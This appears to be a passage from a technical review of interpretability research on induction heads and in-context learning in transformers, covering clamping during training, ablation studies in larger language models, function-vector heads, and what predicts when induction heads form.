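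A useful check on an intervention that changes one direction in a vector is to replace the whole vector at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which changing one direction reduced a language model's preference for the right answer by 141%, while replacing the whole vector reduced it by 124%. When changing a part has a larger effect than replacing the whole, the intervention may be creating some of the effect. Arora, Rathi and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing whole vectors.

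Finding different circuits in two experiments doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Makou and colleagues used an automated search to find the connections that language models need to copy tokens, testing tokens that were common or rare in the training text. The search found different connections for different tokens, and even across repeated runs with similar tokens. But circuits found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others.

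To check that their tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small transformers on a synthetic task in which one cue meant copying from the context and another meant giving a memorised answer. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests correctly found differences in both the connections and what they computed. Researchers should therefore test each circuit on the other's inputs before concluding that the two implement different mechanisms.

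### Clamping during training

Tests on a finished model can't show what its circuit needed in order to form. To study this, Singh and colleagues held different steps of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training. They allowed only one head in the second layer, so that other induction heads couldn't compensate.

| Held at its ideal value | Left to learn | How the loss falls |
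|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then an abrupt drop |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Almost the same |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Abrupt drop in less than half the time |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Fairly smoothly |

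The results suggest that the circuit has three parts: passing on information about the previous token, matching the query, and copying the label. Each part can improve steadily once the other two work. The long plateau arises because no part helps much alone, roughly as in Reddy's model.

It is hard to see how copying develops on its own by testing saved checkpoints. When Singh and colleagues supplied perfect matching to checkpoints saved during ordinary training, copying also seemed to emerge abruptly. But during that training, copying receives little useful signal until matching works, so when it appears to emerge depends partly on the rest of the circuit.

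Clamping also helped explain why the circuit forms later on some datasets. More classes made matching slower to learn without affecting copying, while more labels made copying slower to learn without affecting matching. Either change delays the abrupt drop in loss, so we can't tell from the delay alone which part has become harder to learn.

In a separate experiment, they trained the model with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, repeating this for each head. Every head could learn the task by itself, though more slowly than all eight together. The redundant heads seem to speed up training even though the finished model doesn't need them all.

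The main weakness of clamping is that the results depend on how it is done. When Singh and colleagues fixed a new model's first-layer weights to those of a trained model, the second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights. The second layer has to learn where the first layer writes its information, which depends on the starting weights, so the researchers clamped activations instead. But forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

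Clamping can lead a model to a different solution. When Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the model learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. In ordinary training, they sometimes saw this solution when there were two possible labels, but not when there were more. So a clamping experiment can show that a model is able to learn the remaining steps, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training follows the same path.

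## Whether synthetic results hold in language models

A two-layer model trained only to match and copy hardly needs any other mechanism. A language model has much more to learn, so its induction heads may matter less. Induction heads are easy to find in language models. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models had an induction score of at least 0.87. It is harder to tell how much of a model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

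### The original case

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, as measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens in the context. They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared and the loss difference jumped during the same short period, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens.

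The models' predictions also changed in a way consistent with match-and-copy. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated mentions of "the Dursleys" became easier to predict. The first mention of "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

For small models, the evidence was causal. Ablating the induction heads of small attention-only models removed almost all of the loss difference. Ablating them in small models with feed-forward layers also reduced the difference, but some in-context learning in those models could come from attention and feed-forward layers working together.

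For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations. Their evidence was that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, and they had as few as 15 checkpoints to establish that timing. They acknowledged that a model might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads. The difference in loss between early and late tokens stayed constant afterwards, but the mechanism producing it may have changed.

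### Ablations in larger models

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports ablations on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt labels letter sequences "Foo" if they alternate, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. The model must then label a new sequence, and guessing scores 50%.

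Crosbie and Shutova took the heads with the highest induction scores and replaced each head's output with its average over other text. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers. They also tested leaving the high-scoring heads in place but stopping them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one, such as the labels after each colon. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt.

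| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads ablated | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Random 1% ablated | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads ablated | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Random 3% ablated | 79.7% | 84.1% |

The top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B is only about ten heads, yet removing them lowered performance by 31.6 percentage points. Blocking their attention pattern did similar damage, so the information they take from the positions they attend to evidently matters. Ablation also made examples less useful in ordinary classification. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut the benefit of ten examples by 64%, compared with 12% for random heads.

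*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for recalling lists in order. Ablating 50 induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the probability of moving on to the next item from 0.98 to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Ablating a single head had little effect, as in the small models with redundant heads.

### Function-vector heads

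In both of these studies, the correct output usually appears in the prompt, so a model can copy it. Many few-shot tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt. After "France: Paris", for example, the model has to complete "Australia:" with "Canberra", which requires working out the task. Some attention heads, called function-vector heads, seem to carry a representation of the task from the examples to the query.

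To find function-vector heads, researchers average each attention head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The more this replacement raises the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of each kind did not overlap, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, so ablating many heads with high induction scores can also remove function-vector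 heads.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it sharply. In the smallest model, ablating either kind reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

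The loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement with the 2022 proposal therefore comes from using a different measure.

Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, so the loss of these heads may explain part of the drops in accuracy. Blocking attention to the labels doesn't rule this out, because a head that represents the task presumably has to attend to the labels too. Still, their letter task can be solved by copying "Foo" or "Bar", so it could plausibly depend more on induction heads than naming capitals does.

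The two kinds of head may also develop in related ways. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Some heads started with high induction scores and later became function-vector heads, while none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. It seems unlikely to be a necessary one, because few-shot accuracy barely fell when Şahin and colleagues removed most of the incentive to copy during training.

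The way a model's layers are built also affects how much it relies on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations on three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design, trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary 36-layer model, one was grown from four layers by repeatedly copying layers, and one was looped, using a block of eight layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance than induction heads. But when they ablated a larger share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more performance than the ordinary one.

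In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. So the importance of induction heads can depend on the training procedure, even when the data is identical.

### More varied forms of copying

The standard induction circuit copies one token at a time, but a word can consist of several tokens, as when one tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy the whole word. They took each head's output at the position just before a repeated word, inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared earlier, and checked whether the probability of the word's second token rose. The heads that raised this probability tended to attend to the end of the earlier word, where models usually store its meaning, while ordinary induction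 heads attended to the next token to copy.

Ablating these concept heads in Llama-2-7B made the model worse at translating and naming synonyms, but not at copying random tokens. Ablating ordinary induction heads impaired copying but not the other two tasks. With 32 induction heads ablated, models often paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. The effects of ablating the two kinds of head were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9B.

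Feucht and colleagues also moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. Llama-2-7B often gave the word from the first prompt in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language and kept the word. A head can still have both roles, since the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head in both Llama models.

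A token may also have had several different successors earlier in the text. After a text has mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, a model has to use the context to predict what follows the next "San". Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using random tokens arranged in recurring chunks, such as a b c, b c a and c b a. Here c is followed by a in the second chunk but by b in the third.

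Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from the context. Some induction heads in later layers attended to the successor from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers spread their attention over all successors. Ablating every induction head reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest much worse at the task than it had been.

Saanum and colleagues also ablated one previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it lost almost all ability to choose the right ones. The ablated head must have passed on information about the wider context, while other heads presumably still supplied the previous token.

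Models can even copy an operation. In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the answer that fits the pattern is 7, which appears nowhere in the examples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced how Gemma-2 9B solves such problems. At each example's answer, some heads attend to the preceding equals sign, where the model has computed the ordinary sum. Ye and colleagues think these heads detect that the given answer is one higher than that sum. At the final equals sign, later heads attend to the example answers and copy the add-one operation from them.

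The layout resembles the two-head circuit, with an operation in place of a token. Several later heads each contribute part of the operation. For example, one raises the score of the ordinary sum plus one, and another lowers the score of the ordinary sum. With 16 examples, the model was right 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. The same replacement in six random heads had little effect.

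In Llama 2, these heads were in later layers than the known function-vector heads, and no head belonged to both groups. Ye and colleagues suggest the later heads are a special case of the same general mechanism, used when a task has a second step. A model without any of these abilities could still pass a recall benchmark with single-token keys and one value per key.

### Adding copying exercises to pretraining

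If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz tested this with Bi-Induct, which inserts copying exercises before some of the natural texts used in training. Each exercise consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. One variant reverses the second copy, and another mixes both directions. The chance of inserting an exercise before a text fell steadily from 50% to zero over the run, so there was about one exercise for every four texts overall.

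They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds per size. At each size, every variant used the same amount of compute as a model trained only on natural text, so the exercises replaced some of that text.

In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers. The paper calls this effect reliable, but at one billion parameters the natural-text model had the earlier and stronger heads. Reversed exercises produced hardly any heads that copied backwards.

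None of this led to consistent gains in few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best variant at one billion parameters averaged 24.3%, against 24.2% for natural text. These benchmarks may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since the natural-text average rose only from 22.7% to 24.2% as model size grew almost eightfold. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the variants performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly best at one billion parameters.

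The exercises also made ordinary text harder to predict, but less so in larger models. In the smallest models, perplexity was 25.8 with forward exercises and 21.8 without them. In the largest, it was 14.9 with them and 14.1 without.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text only | Forward exercises | Reversed exercises | Both directions |
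|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% | −5.3% | −19.2% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% | −8.3% | −12.5% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% | −12.9% | −8.7% |

The natural-text models lost the most at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that early exercises lead the model to use several heads that can replace one another, whereas natural text leads it to depend on a few.

The size of these differences is uncertain. Ablating random heads in the smallest natural-text model improved its accuracy by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. At one billion parameters, the natural-text model may have lost more accuracy because its induction heads were stronger. The ablation also selected heads by induction score alone, so it may have removed function-vector heads, which matter for such tasks. But the lack of consistent few-shot gains doesn't depend on the ablations, and it is good evidence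 that raising induction scores is not enough to produce them.

### Present or needed

High induction scores show that a model has a match-and-copy mechanism, but not that it needs that mechanism for a given task. Other heads may be able to take over, or the model may do the task with a different mechanism.

Across the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, those with higher maximum induction scores tended to gain more from context, but the correlation was not statistically significant. With only eight models, this is weak evidence either way. Ablating the best induction head impaired copying, but ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer impaired it about as much or more. A large effect from ablating a head therefore doesn't show that copying depends mainly on attention.

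A low score can mislead too. Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads by penalising their attention pattern during training. Some models ended up with low scores but could still repeat random sequences, because they had learned to read the information from neighbouring positions. When Şahin and colleagues instead reset the weights of induction heads during training, the model formed more of them than usual. It seems hard to keep a model from learning to copy as long as copying helps it predict the training data.

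### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied which properties of training lead to induction heads. They trained small GPT-2 models on web text with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences per update) and context lengths C (the number of tokens in each sequence). The heads started to form after roughly

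574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it is about 780 updates but 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the heads earlier in updates and later in tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula's predictions correlated closely with observed results for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

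The formula predicts when induction heads will form if the data produce them at all. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Longer natural texts contain more repeated pairs, so Aoyama and colleagues varied the repetition while keeping the context length fixed. More repetition made the induction scores rise faster but didn't change when the rise began.

They then generated text from the statistics of natural token pairs and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, as in A B … A. Reliability is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed at 10% frequency and 90% reliability but not at 90% frequency and 10% reliability, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. Evidently, copying has to be right often enough for induction heads to form, and more opportunities to copy don't fully make up for poor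 reliability.

The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

A reliability of about 16% is enough when the frequency is 90%, but it has to be about 89% when the frequency is 1%. These numbers come from two-layer models with contexts of 64 tokens, so they probably don't apply exactly to large language models.

Fully synthetic data allowed tests of other properties. If each token was independent of the one before it in the underlying process, no head developed a high induction score, even at 90% frequency and 90% reliability, though some other measures showed partial copying. Natural-looking word frequencies and groups of similar words mattered only near the boundary. For example, at 10% frequency and 30% reliability, induction heads formed only when the data had both properties.

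### What only synthetic tasks can settle

The strongest argument for synthetic tasks is that they can show whether a mechanism can arise and which conditions cause it. Natural text alone can't show this, because its properties vary together. A longer passage contains more repeated pairs, but also more distractors and greater distances between matches. A researcher has to generate or edit data to change one of these while holding the others fixed, as Aoyama and colleagues did with frequency and reliability.

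Minimal models can also show what a mechanism doesn't require. The complete circuit formed in the two-head model of Muşat and colleagues without grammar, word meanings or stored facts, so it needs none of them. No experiment on a model trained only on ordinary text could establish this, because all three are always present in that setting.

Even if language models don't use the circuit for most few-shot tasks, the synthetic result still explains how their induction heads can form. Some results carry over more directly. For example, a circuit trained on Gaussian vectors helped a model match handwritten characters, and better recall closed most of the gap in language-model loss between a gated convolution and a transformer.

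The effect of context length shows why it is useful to experiment on both synthetic tasks and web text. In associative recall, the circuit forms later when contexts are longer. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on web text, longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer updates, because each update included more tokens and more repeated pairs. Measured in tokens, the heads formed later on web text too, so part of the disagreement comes from the unit. The recall result alone would have led to the wrong prediction about the number of updates on web text, but it shows that longer contexts make matching harder, which is easy to miss when studying only web text.
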